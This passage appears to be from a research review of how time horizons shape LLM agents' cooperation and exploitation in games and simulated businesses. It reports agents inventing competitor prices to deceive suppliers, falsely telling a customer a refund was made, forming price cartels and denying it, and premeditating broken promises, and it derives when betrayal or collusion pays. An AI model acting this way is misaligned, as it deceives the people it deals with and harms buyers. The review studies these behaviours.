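A model can carry information without using it for the decision at hand. The information may be there because the prompt contains it or because it helps to predict some other word. For example, deadlines are ordered from seconds to centuries in the activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, yet about half the time the model chose money that would arrive too late in the investment problem.

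*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) tested this gap in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. People take different risks after a loss that is only on paper than after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett found a direction in the model's layer 18 activations that distinguished the two situations, including in prompts they had not used to find it. They then added the direction at several strengths while the model answered 648 questions about bets and investments. The median change in both the amount staked and the preferred level of risk was zero at every strength. The average stake rose by 7 to 15 Swiss francs, on a scale of up to 1,000, and it also rose when they subtracted the direction.

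Walsh and Barkett found that other features of the prompts, such as the topic and the size of the sums, mostly explained the correlation between signal strength and stakes. Stakes were 84 francs larger for each standard deviation increase in the signal, but the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant after they controlled for these features. Such features could also explain differences between rationales that mention the horizon and those that don't.

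In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) found that a probe on any layer of Llama-3-8B could detect whether the opponent in a prisoner's dilemma had been cooperating or defecting. This was an easy test, because each opponent had made the same move throughout. The signal had little influence on the model's own choice. Switching off the five attention heads that focused most on the opponent's past moves changed the probability of cooperating by only 0.04. However, setting the activation along one direction at layer 22 moved that probability from 0 to 0.925.

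This direction strongly controls cooperation, but it probably has little to do with the future. The internal pattern associated with it appeared when the moves were named "Cooperate" and "Defect", even with rescaled payoffs, and vanished when the researchers renamed them "Circle" and "Square". Three larger models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, cooperated in every round under the original names when they answered without reasoning, but only 36 to 52 percent of the time under the neutral names. Repeated-game studies that use the word "cooperate" may therefore be measuring a response to the word as well as to later rounds.

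Even successful steering along a direction does not prove that the model normally uses it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) points out that interventions with the same effect on behaviour need not correspond to a single internal representation. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated their extraction on new prompts, they got an almost unrelated direction, and setting the activation along it had hardly any effect.

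### From money questions to repeated games

The internal evidence about time preference comes almost entirely from one small model answering isolated questions. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report patching effects at a similar relative depth in models of other sizes, but they probed and steered only Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Their prompts for patching preferences and testing deadlines were all about money, and none of their tasks included a partner who could retaliate. The DeepSeek study uses a repeated game but doesn't measure time preference. Neither study shows what happens inside a model when it weighs a gain now against a partner's later punishment.

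Activation patching could test this. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a patient agent that trusts its partner should cooperate when the chance of the game ending after each round is 10 percent and defect when it is 75 percent. A researcher could give a model two prompts that differ only in that number, call the moves "Circle" and "Square", and copy a component's activations from one run into the other. If this changed the model's move, the researcher could repeat the test with prompts that differ only in the partner's record. A component that changed the move in the first test but not in the second would be a good candidate for representing the time horizon rather than trust.

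The test requires a model that responds to the horizon and whose activations are accessible. Researchers outside Google and OpenAI cannot use Gemini 2.5 Flash or o4-mini because they lack access to those models' activations. DeepSeek-V3.1 is a better candidate, since its weights are public and its thinking mode responded to the stated discount factor in the donation games.

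## Whether longer horizons make agents more cooperative

Suppose the workshop's owner adds a sentence about long-term results to the purchasing agent's prompt, and the agent then cheats less. The owner still can't tell whether the agent now gives later orders more weight. The sentence may have changed what the agent expects from the supplier, or it may have hinted at the behavior the owner wanted.

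The clearest causal evidence comes from experiments that changed the stated chance of another round. Some models stopped cooperating when that chance was low. Other studies kept the game the same and changed how agents reason about it or how much of the past they can see. These changes often had large effects on cooperation, but usually for reasons that have little to do with discounting.

### How strongly the partner responds

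In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating always costs the agent 1 point and gives its partner 2, whatever the partner does. Suppose the partner reacts only to the agent's last move. Let q be the difference between its chance of cooperating after the agent cooperates and its chance after the agent defects. Cooperating now costs 1 point and adds 2q points, on average, to the agent's next round, so it is worthwhile when

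2qd ≥ 1, so d ≥ 1/(2q)

| Partner's response, q | Lowest d that makes cooperation worthwhile | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit for tat) | 0.5 | 2 rounds |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 3 rounds |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 6 rounds |
| 0.5 | 1 | Unlimited |
| Below 0.5 | No possible value | None is long enough |

Extending an agent's horizon from two rounds to 100 should therefore have no effect if q is 0.4. The agent also acts on the q it expects, which may be wrong. An intervention can raise cooperation by changing d or the expected q, but only a change in d is a change in horizon.

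### One sentence about the total score

*SODE* tested the effect of reminding agents that the best move in a single round may not produce the highest total score. The agents played 30-round games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 against four programmed partners, whose chance of cooperating depended on both players' previous moves. The two generous partners opened with cooperation, always cooperated after the agent cooperated, and sometimes cooperated after it defected. The two extortionate partners opened with defection, never cooperated after the agent defected, and only sometimes cooperated after it cooperated. The last two columns give the agent's long-run average payoff per round, calculated from the partners' cooperation probabilities.

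| Partner | Cooperates after the agent cooperates | Cooperates after the agent defects | Agent's average if it always cooperates | Agent's average if it always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly generous | 100% | 18–36% | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Mildly generous | 100% | 8–15% | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Mildly extortionate | 79–86% | 0% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Strongly extortionate | 54–69% | 0% | 1.9 | 1.0 |

An extortionate partner takes the larger share of the gains from cooperation. Against an agent that always cooperates, the strong version averages about 3.7 points a round. Compared with mutual defection, the partner gains 2.7 points a round and the agent only 0.9.

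The researchers measured how much more often each model cooperated with the generous partners than with the extortionate ones. For Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, this gap rose from 0.53 without the reminder to 0.80 with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, an instruction-tuned model that does not reason at length, the gap barely changed, from −0.12 to −0.10. The effect on reasoning models looks nearly twice as large in one summary table because the table compares Qwen3-8B's 0.80 with an average of 0.29 for three reasoning models, two of which never received the reminder.

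A longer horizon should not widen the gap, because a patient agent that knew these strategies would cooperate with all four partners until the last round, leaving a gap close to zero. An agent that did not know them might refuse to cooperate with an extortionate partner in the hope of better treatment, as people sometimes do, but these partners were programs with fixed strategies. The better evidence for a longer horizon is that Qwen3-8B kept cooperating with generous partners for longer when it had the reminder. Its cooperation with extortionate partners collapsed with or without the reminder.

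The original prompt already gave the exact number of rounds and asked for the highest total score. The reminder added only a warning against the move with the best immediate payoff, which in a prisoner's dilemma comes close to recommending cooperation.

Qwen3-8B's reasoning also suggests that its original mistake was ignoring how its partner would react, rather than discounting steeply. In one early round, it assumed that its partner would cooperate with some probability p, calculated that cooperating would earn 3p and defecting 4p + 1, and defected. Defecting is correct at any horizon if p does not depend on what the agent does. The model had in effect set q to zero, and the reminder may have led it to account for its partner's reaction.

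Pairing the model with a partner that cooperates at random would help separate these explanations. Such a partner behaves the same way whatever the model does, so even a long horizon gives the model no reason to cooperate. If the reminder still raised cooperation, the model would be treating it as a hint to cooperate.

The researchers also tested the reminder in groups of five copies of a model, where every pair played ten-round matches and two of the five were told to be forgiving and keep cooperating. Qwen3-8B cooperated more and defected later with the reminder, and the effect on Llama was again weaker. Without the reminder, the two cooperators raised cooperation among the ordinary Qwen3-8B agents by 14 percentage points but lowered it among the ordinary Llama agents by about 12.

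### Seeing more of the past

*The Memory Curse* varied how many earlier rounds the agents could see, from none to 80, while keeping the stated chance of another round at 99 percent. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, and the prompt always told them to maximise their long-run total. The seven models were all open, had 7 to 120 billion parameters, and were well behind the strongest models of December 2026.

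The agents played three games besides the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, three players each choose whether to put a point into a pool, which grows by half before all three share it equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, the lower claimant gains 2 more points and the higher claimant loses 2. In the trust game, one player gets 10 points from mutual cooperation but can get 20 by betraying a cooperator. With Grim partners, the thresholds for d are 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, 0.25 in the traveler's dilemma, and about 0.63 for the tempted player in the trust game. The stated d of 0.99 is far above all of them, so a patient agent that trusted its partners should have cooperated in every game.

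Cooperation was lower with 80 visible rounds than with two in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices for some of these combinations.

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47 | 92 | 23 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3 | 93 | 58 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 26 | 89 | 35 | 8 |
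| Llama 4 Scout, public goods | 4 | 83 | 63 | 46 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 15 | 38 | 39 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The low cooperation rates with no history make sense because nobody can punish a defection. The 18 declines with longer histories vary in size. Mistral-7B's cooperation in the trust game, for example, fell by only three points. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models almost always cooperated when they could see at least one past round.

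The researchers link the declines to a loss of forward-looking reasoning. In about 378,000 reasoning traces, they counted forward-looking terms such as "future" and "long-term", and backward-looking or defensive ones such as "risk", "betray" and "pattern". With 80 visible rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50 percent of the terms counted in the ten stable combinations and 34 percent in the 18 that declined.

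This is weak evidence that the horizon caused the difference. The forward-looking list includes phrases about mutual benefit and about maintaining or continuing cooperation. An agent that had decided to cooperate for any reason would probably write such phrases, so the measure of horizon partly reflects the decision to cooperate.

With 80 visible rounds, agents that answered without written reasoning cooperated more than agents that reasoned in 17 of the 28 combinations, less in four and equally often in seven, although many of the differences were small. If reasoning about the future sustained cooperation, removing written reasoning should also have reduced it. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of the trust game without reasoning and in 7 percent of rounds with it. Gemma-3-12B showed the opposite pattern in the public goods game, never contributing without reasoning and contributing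 53 percent of the time with it.

When models answer without reasoning, much of their cooperation looks like habit. Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when it answered directly, even when neither player could see any earlier round.

### Training on forward-looking reasoning

To test causation more directly, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 reasoning traces from the public goods game. Six models wrote the traces, and another language model scored how forward-looking, coherent and specific each one was. The researchers kept the high-scoring traces regardless of the final choice. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices with 80 visible rounds.

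| Game | Before training | After training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3 | 100.0 | +14.7 |
| Public goods | 50.3 | 99.9 | +49.6 |
| Trust game | 34.8 | 100.0 | +65.2 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6 | 95.9 | +79.3 |

Of the selected traces, 98 percent ended in cooperation, so the training data almost always paired forward-looking reasoning with a cooperative choice. A model trained on these traces could learn to think further ahead and cooperate as a result, or simply to cooperate and write the kind of text that usually precedes cooperation. Either would produce the results in the table. Leaving the choice out of the selection rule did not help much, because selecting for the reasoning style also selected mostly cooperative traces.

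The improvement in games outside the training data makes simple copying less likely, but only the traveler's dilemma is a strong test. A0 was the label for the cooperative move in the training data, and it is also the label for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and trust game prompts that *The Memory Curse* lists. In the traveler's dilemma, A0 is the least cooperative claim and A3 the most cooperative, so a model that had only learned to answer A0 would have done worse. The trained model must have learned something more general, though that could be a preference for cooperating rather than a longer horizon. Its results in this game were also less stable, with 12 to 25 percent of runs collapsing into defection at some history lengths.

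The researchers could have tested the trained model in a prisoner's dilemma with a 75 percent chance of stopping after each round, where even a patient agent should defect. Continued cooperation would show that the training had taught it to cooperate regardless of the future. They could also have trained a second copy on equally cooperative traces without forward-looking reasoning and compared the two.

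### Replacing the history

A longer history lengthens the prompt and adds more records of defection. To separate these effects, the researchers kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced most of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The last column shows the percentage of cooperative choices when only the latest two rounds were real.

| Model | Only 2 rounds visible | 80 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real rounds |
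|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51 | 7 | 97 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45 | 2 | 88 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51 | 10 | 84 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29 | 3 | 36 |

Prompt length therefore does not explain the decline. All five models cooperated more with the invented history than when they saw only two rounds, so a long memory can increase cooperation if the record is good. The increase shrank as the researchers restored real rounds, and with 40 real rounds Llama 4 Scout's cooperation was back down to 12 percent.

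These conditions all had the same stated chance of another round and the same goal for the agents, but differed in the evidence about the partner. An agent that sees 78 rounds of cooperation, or dozens of defections, has good reason to expect more of the same. The models may instead have continued the pattern without forming any expectation. Neither explanation requires the models to have changed how much they valued later rounds.

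Agents with different memories also behaved differently within the same group. In a public goods game among three GPT-OSS-20B agents, the one that saw two past rounds contributed 38 percent of the time, while the two that saw 80 contributed 5 percent of the time. All three were told the same thing about future rounds. The effect did not appear in Llama 4 Scout agents, which contributed about 90 percent of the time with either memory.

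### Agents that evaluate future play

A more direct way to lengthen an agent's horizon is to build the longer horizon into its decision procedure. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, did this with Qwen 3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, and compared three procedures:

- The basic agent chose a move directly, with its reasoning switched off.
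- The myopic agent predicted its partner's next move and then chose a reply.
- The planning agent inferred its partner's strategy from the history, simulated how its own possible strategies would perform against it in later rounds, and chose the best.

Each agent played a copy of itself for at least 200 rounds, after which the game continued with probability 0.75. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents received 3 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. If only one defected, it received 5 and its partner received −5. Four other games covered situations such as price promotions and the sale of goods of uncertain quality. All the agents received the same rules, history and list of strategies, along with an instruction in the prompt to expect a partner that would cooperate, retaliate for three rounds if exploited, and then forgive.

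In rounds 190 to 200 of the prisoner's dilemma, the planning agents followed the cooperative path 99.5 percent of the time, while the basic and myopic agents never did. When Kang hid the payoffs and let agents learn them from noisy rewards, the planning agents followed it 72.7 percent of the time, the myopic agents 15 percent and the basic agents never. The planning agents also ranked above the rest in the other four games.

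This is the best evidence among these studies that looking further ahead can produce cooperation, because the model and the information stayed the same. But with known payoffs, a myopic agent that followed its procedure correctly could not cooperate, because defecting always scores more in a single round. The agents also differed in more than their horizons, because the planning agent chose between whole strategies, including the cooperative one. Kang mathematically analyses a version that infers the partner's strategy in the same way but considers only the current round. Including that version in the experiment would have better isolated the effect of the horizon.

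The prompt's description of the partner also mattered. Kang proves that planning agents eventually come close to equilibrium play if, among other conditions, the partner's actual strategy is among those they consider. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, so the proof does not guarantee cooperation. In these experiments the prompt suggested a cooperative equilibrium, and the partner behaved as described because it was a copy with the same prompt. The planning agent therefore had both a long horizon and good reason to expect its partner to respond.

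### Cooperation without a longer future

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repetition with other ways of making cooperation worthwhile. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B in the same four types of game as *The Memory Curse*. It prompted each agent to maximise its own points. In the repeated games, agents saw the last three rounds, and there was an 80 percent chance of another round after each one.

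Two of the alternatives work even if there is no later round. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, suppose two agents sign a contract under which a lone defector must give its partner 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 from defecting. An agent that cares only about the current round should therefore cooperate, whatever its partner does.

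A mediator is a third party that moves on behalf of any agent that delegates to it. It can commit to cooperating if both agents delegate and defecting otherwise. If one agent delegates, the other then earns 2 by delegating too and 1 by defecting on its own. If one agent defects, the other earns 1 whether it delegates or defects, so it loses nothing by delegating.

The table shows average scores across the four games, where 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. They could not run this simulation for reputation, where partners change every round.

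| Arrangement | Six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, each with a visible record | 0.32 | – |
| Changing partners, with former partners' records too | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition clearly helped. Before selection, contracts did better than repetition without requiring any patience. Mediators may have too, but the difference between mediators and repetition is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Selection then raised the score under repetition to 0.99 without making the games any longer, because models that did badly against the others became rarer and the remaining ones cooperated with each other almost all the time. A moderate score in a mixed group may therefore reflect the partners as much as the horizon.

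The ranking applies to these particular designs. Tewolde notes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the agents proposed and voted on their own mediators and contracts, which may have contributed to the high scores. Contracts also state the new incentives openly, while a reputation system requires an agent to interpret another agent's record and predict how strangers will interpret its own.

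### When partners change

The comparison between repetition and reputation is the most directly relevant to the time horizon. Both gave agents an 80 percent chance of another round, but under reputation the next round was with a randomly chosen partner who could see the agent's record. The average score was 0.59 under repetition and 0.32 under reputation. Adding the records of former partners lowered it to 0.23.

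A good reputation benefits an agent only if other agents reward it, and these models hardly did. Tewolde and colleagues found that agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record yet. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners that had just defected, so a good record may still have been better than a bad one. But with the payoffs above and d = 0.8, cooperating for the sake of the next round is worthwhile only if q is at least 0.625. If partners consider all three visible rounds, the same cooperative act can be rewarded more than once, so a smaller response in each round is enough. An agent that expected strangers to defect regardless of its record would have no reason to cooperate at any horizon.

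Longer games did not help under reputation either. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues varied the probability of another round between 0.7 and 0.9, and agents with changing partners did better when the probability was lower. They call this counterintuitive, but averaging may partly explain it. Agents without a record received more cooperation, and first rounds make up about 30 percent of play at 0.7 but only 10 percent at 0.9. With a fixed partner, varying the probability made little difference, which is unsurprising because all the values were above the threshold of 0.5.

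### When a longer horizon should help

A longer horizon should increase cooperation when it takes the agent past the threshold for its particular partner. The agent must also expect its current or next partner to treat it better for having cooperated, and be able to work out that this benefit outweighs what it gives up by cooperating. Many of the models above failed at one of these steps even though the stated future was already long enough, so lengthening it would not have helped them. A longer horizon also adds little when a contract makes cooperation immediately beneficial.

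The studies have not yet varied the horizon and the partner's response independently. An experiment could do this with two continuation probabilities and two programmed partners, using payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. One partner would play tit for tat, and the other would cooperate at random half the time. The prompt would describe each partner's program so that the agent did not have to guess it.

| Agent | Tit for tat, 30% chance of another round | Tit for tat, 90% chance | Random partner, 30% chance | Random partner, 90% chance |
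|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and calculating | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Counts only the current round | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Treats a long game as a cue to cooperate | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Cooperates out of habit | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Researchers could then add the reminder from *SODE*, or switch to the fine-tuned model from *The Memory Curse*, and see which row the agent's behavior now matches. If the agent started cooperating with the random partner, it would not have become more far-sighted in any useful sense.

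In the workshop, q depends largely on what the supplier can observe. If the supplier cannot tell a false report of missing boxes from a true one, the terms it offers later will hardly depend on whether the purchasing agent is honest, so an agent that plans years ahead has no more reason to report truthfully than one that plans for Monday. A delivery record that both sides can check would change that, and it might encourage honesty more than any sentence in the prompt about the long term.

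## Whether longer horizons make agents exploit others

Suppose two suppliers sell the workshop the same parts, and each uses a language model agent to set its prices. If the agents plan only for this week's sales, they will keep undercutting each other and the workshop will get low prices. If they plan a year ahead, they may find that both suppliers earn more by keeping prices high. Game theorists would call that cooperation, even though the workshop pays more.

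Patience can also help one agent cheat a partner who trusts it. The purchasing agent could pay on time for months, so that the supplier offers it more credit, and then refuse to pay for the largest order of the year. Experiments have produced plenty of collusion in simulated markets, but much weaker evidence that agents build trust in order to betray it later. Many of the other abuses that researchers have recorded would benefit an agent whatever its horizon, or would benefit only an agent that ignores later rounds.

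### Cooperation that harms buyers

Let two sellers offer identical goods at the same unit cost. Buyers choose the cheaper seller and divide evenly if the prices are equal. M is the total profit per round at the monopoly price, the price that a single seller would choose. If both sellers charge it, each earns M/2 a round, worth

(M/2) / (1 − d)

A seller that charges one cent less takes every customer and earns almost M, but only once. If its rival then sells at cost forever, neither earns anything afterwards. Keeping to the shared price is worthwhile when

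(M/2) / (1 − d) ≥ M, so 1 − d ≤ 1/2 and d ≥ 0.5

Two equal sellers can therefore sustain the monopoly price with an effective horizon of only two rounds. M cancels out, so the same threshold applies to every shared price between cost and the monopoly price.

Collusion becomes harder as the number of sellers grows, because each one gets a smaller share. It is also harder when rivals are slow to notice a price cut. With n sellers, a seller that undercuts secretly for L days earns M on each of those days, and keeping to the shared price is worthwhile only when

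d^L ≥ 1 − 1/n

| Sellers | Rivals react the next day | Rivals react after 7 days | Rivals react after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

These discount factors are per day. The hardest case, with five sellers and a month's delay, requires an effective horizon of about 135 days. That is long compared with the other thresholds, but anyone who plans a business for a full year easily exceeds it.

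A high cooperation rate between sellers harms buyers, who can lose much more than the sellers gain. In the Cournot game that Yao and colleagues ran with Gemini 3.1 Pro, two firms cooperated by cutting their output from 5 units each to 3.75. This raises their profit per unit from 5 to 7.5 and their combined profit by 6.25 a round. Buyers' benefit in this game is half the square of total output, so it falls from 50 to about 28, a loss of nearly 22.

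### Pricing experiments

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer ran an early test of this in 2024, with two language model agents setting prices for competing firms. The GPT-4 agents reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. The researchers also analyzed the agents' written reasoning and found that concern about a price war contributed to the high prices. GPT-4 is now outdated, so the experiment is useful mainly for its design.

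Fish and colleagues later adapted this game into the collusion test in *EconEvals*. Both versions first check that a model can price well without a competitor. Otherwise, an agent that set high prices because it misunderstood demand would appear to be colluding.

Even a competent agent may charge a high price for reasons unrelated to later rounds, such as copying its rival or aiming for a comfortable margin. Adding a third seller would help separate these reasons from patience. At a continuation probability of 0.6, two patient sellers can sustain a shared high price but three cannot, because the threshold is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.67 for three. Agents that weigh the gain from undercutting against the price war should therefore start competing when the third seller joins, while agents that charge high prices for other reasons would keep doing so.

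### Trust built for later betrayal

Betrayal works only if the partner keeps cooperating until it can no longer retaliate. In the ten-round game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a Grim partner, an agent that cooperates until the last round and then defects earns 32 points, while one that always cooperates earns 30 and one that defects from the start earns 14.

Early cooperation cannot show good intent here, because an honest agent and one that waits until the last round to cheat make the same first nine moves. If one in ten purchasing agents plans to wait like this, then one in ten of those with nine clean rounds still plans to cheat. A clean record rules out only the agents that would have cheated sooner.

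When the relationship has no known end, patience can work in either direction. Suppose that one order is K times the usual size, with all its payoffs multiplied by K, and that ordinary orders follow it. Cheating on the large order is worth 5K + d/(1 − d), while staying honest is worth 3K + 3d/(1 − d). Cheating pays when

K > d / (1 − d)

The right-hand side is the effective horizon minus one. With an order ten times the usual size, an agent cheats if its horizon is shorter than 11 rounds. It also has to behave well until the order arrives, which any agent with a horizon of at least two rounds has reason to do.

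Agents with horizons between two and 11 rounds would therefore build up trust and then betray it. Agents with a one-round horizon would cheat immediately, and those with horizons longer than 11 rounds would stay honest. But even agents with long horizons would cheat on the large order if it were also the last one, because they would have no later business to protect.

### Promises and private plans

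An observer who sees only moves cannot tell a planned betrayal from a change of mind. To separate the two, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split each round into three steps in *When Agents Lie*. Five agents first wrote down privately what they intended to do, then announced a move to the group one after another, and finally chose their actual moves. The researchers counted a broken promise as premeditated if the agent's private plan differed from its announcement.

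They tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in six games, with 20 trials of ten rounds for each combination. In one game, Diner's Dilemma, five agents share a restaurant bill and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Each earns 3 if they all order the cheap meal and 2 if they all order the expensive one. If only one orders the expensive meal, it earns 6.8 and the others earn 1.8 each.

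GPT-5.2 broke its promise 96.7 percent of the time in this game but only 15.3 percent of the time in another, where the reward depended on the group's lowest effort. Claude broke its promises between 0 and 61.9 percent of the time, depending on the game. In the settings with the most broken promises, the model's private plan had already described breaking the promise in more than 90 percent of cases.

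"Premeditated" here means only that the agent planned the lie at the start of the same round, not several rounds earlier. The classification also relies on what the agent wrote, which may not reflect how it reached its decision.

The timing of the lies is more informative. The agents mostly lied more at the start than later, the opposite of what late betrayal would produce. In Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke its announcement in every first round, in 6 percent of second rounds and in 12 to 28 percent of later ones. In a public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude both lied 97 to 100 percent of the time at the start and less than 10 percent by the end. Only GPT-5.2 in Volunteer's Dilemma, where one agent must pay a cost or everyone loses, lied more as play went on. Its rate rose from 10 percent to between 33 and 38 percent by the fifth round and stayed high, but only 4.5 percent of its broken promises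 in that game were premeditated.

The experiment gave agents little reason to save a lie for a later round. The planning prompt describes the three steps of a single round, so an agent in the first round may not have expected a second. To test properly for late betrayal, researchers would tell the agent that there will be ten rounds, ask for a private plan covering all of them, and check whether the agent planned to lie only in the last.

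Some broken promises also hurt nobody. Groups of Llama agents usually announced the expensive meal but ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99 each. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap meal but ordered the expensive one, and earned 2.00 each. Llama and GPT-5.2 agents broke their word about equally often, so the rate of broken promises is a poor measure of exploitation.

Exploitation did appear when Shi and colleagues mixed the models. One Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 a round, compared with 2.37 for the others. Among four Claude agents it earned 0.02, compared with 2.62. Llama would earn these payoffs if it ordered the cheap meal in about 31 percent of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52 percent with Claude, while the others always ordered the expensive one. Across all the mixed groups, Shi and colleagues report payoff gaps of up to 5 points, the most that Diner's Dilemma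 allows.

The gaps were there from the first round, before the agents had built up any trust. GPT-5.2 and Claude also ordered the expensive meal when they played with each other, which is the best choice for an agent that considers only the current round. Llama lost because it treated announcements as commitments. The other agents could have produced this result without planning ahead.

Models differ enough that a finding about one is a poor guide to another. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Cuhel, Za and Panos) analyses more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models differed markedly in how readily they forgave and exploited others in repeated games, and some responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational. Adding such an instruction to make an agent more far-sighted could therefore increase exploitation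 by one model and reduce it in another.

Cuhel and colleagues could partly predict a model's behaviour from five to ten trial scenarios. Their method explained 51 percent of the variation on average and 70 percent at best. A buyer could use a short test to identify the worst risks, but would still have to monitor the agent afterwards.

### A year of running a vending machine

Short matrix games leave little room for schemes that take months to work. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, has run longer tests. Its original benchmark, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), tested whether agents could stay coherent while running a vending machine. The paper reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but that every model had runs that broke down, for example because the agent forgot its orders. An agent that forgets its orders can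 neglect future profit even if it values that profit as much as present profit.

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Suppliers may cheat it or go out of business. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. According to the prompt, only the agent's bank balance at the end of the year will count.

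Under that rule, a dollar earned on the first day counts as much as one earned on the last, so the agent has no reason to discount money within the year. The rule also gives the agent a known last day. A patient, calculating agent that is willing to cheat would therefore treat its suppliers well for most of the year and exploit them in the final weeks.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares the conduct of several recent models. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up. The balances in the table are averages over five or six runs without competitors.

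| Model | Final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games against rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
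| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but never colluded |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices to suppliers |

The most common lie to suppliers was an invented offer from a competitor. On day 6 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. It told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had just refused, and the new supplier matched it. On day 200 of another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's prices. It also claimed to have dealt with that distributor for months, when it had been about three weeks.

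A lie of this kind becomes more attractive as the horizon grows, because the agent tells it once and saves money on every later order. If the agent bought 100 sodas a week, the lie on day 6 would save $35 a week, or nearly $1,800 over the rest of the year. Suppose the lie also carried an immediate risk, such as the supplier taking offence and refusing to sell, and that the expected cost of this risk was $100. The agent should then lie if its effective horizon is three weeks or longer, and tell the truth otherwise.

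The order changes if suppliers can check the competitor's price. An invoice or a call to the competitor would expose the invented price, and an agent with a long horizon would have more business to lose. Suppliers make no such check in the quoted examples.

The lies don't cluster at the end of the year either. In the reported examples, Claude Opus 5.5 lied on days 6 and 200, and Grok 4.7 invented a rival's price on day 303. Andon Labs chose these cases as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often agents lied in each month. But they do show that agents would lie to a supplier at first contact, which is not how an agent would behave if it were building trust to exploit later.

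Refunds are even less informative about an agent's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 told one customer that it had processed a refund when it had not, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. If the customer's complaints to others cannot reduce later sales, refusing the refund is more profitable whatever the agent's horizon. An agent that pays anyway is being fair or cautious about consequences that the simulation may not include.

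### Cartels and dependent rivals

The arena version of the benchmark puts several agents' machines at the same location. The agents can email, trade with and pay one another, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. The arena resembles the pricing game above and runs for a year of daily rounds, with a known end.

Several Claude models fixed prices. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, directed rivals to expensive suppliers, and months later denied having done so. It also sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals desperate for stock. Misdirecting a rival costs the agent nothing at the time and benefits it later by raising the rival's costs, so it is better evidence of foresight than an invented quote.

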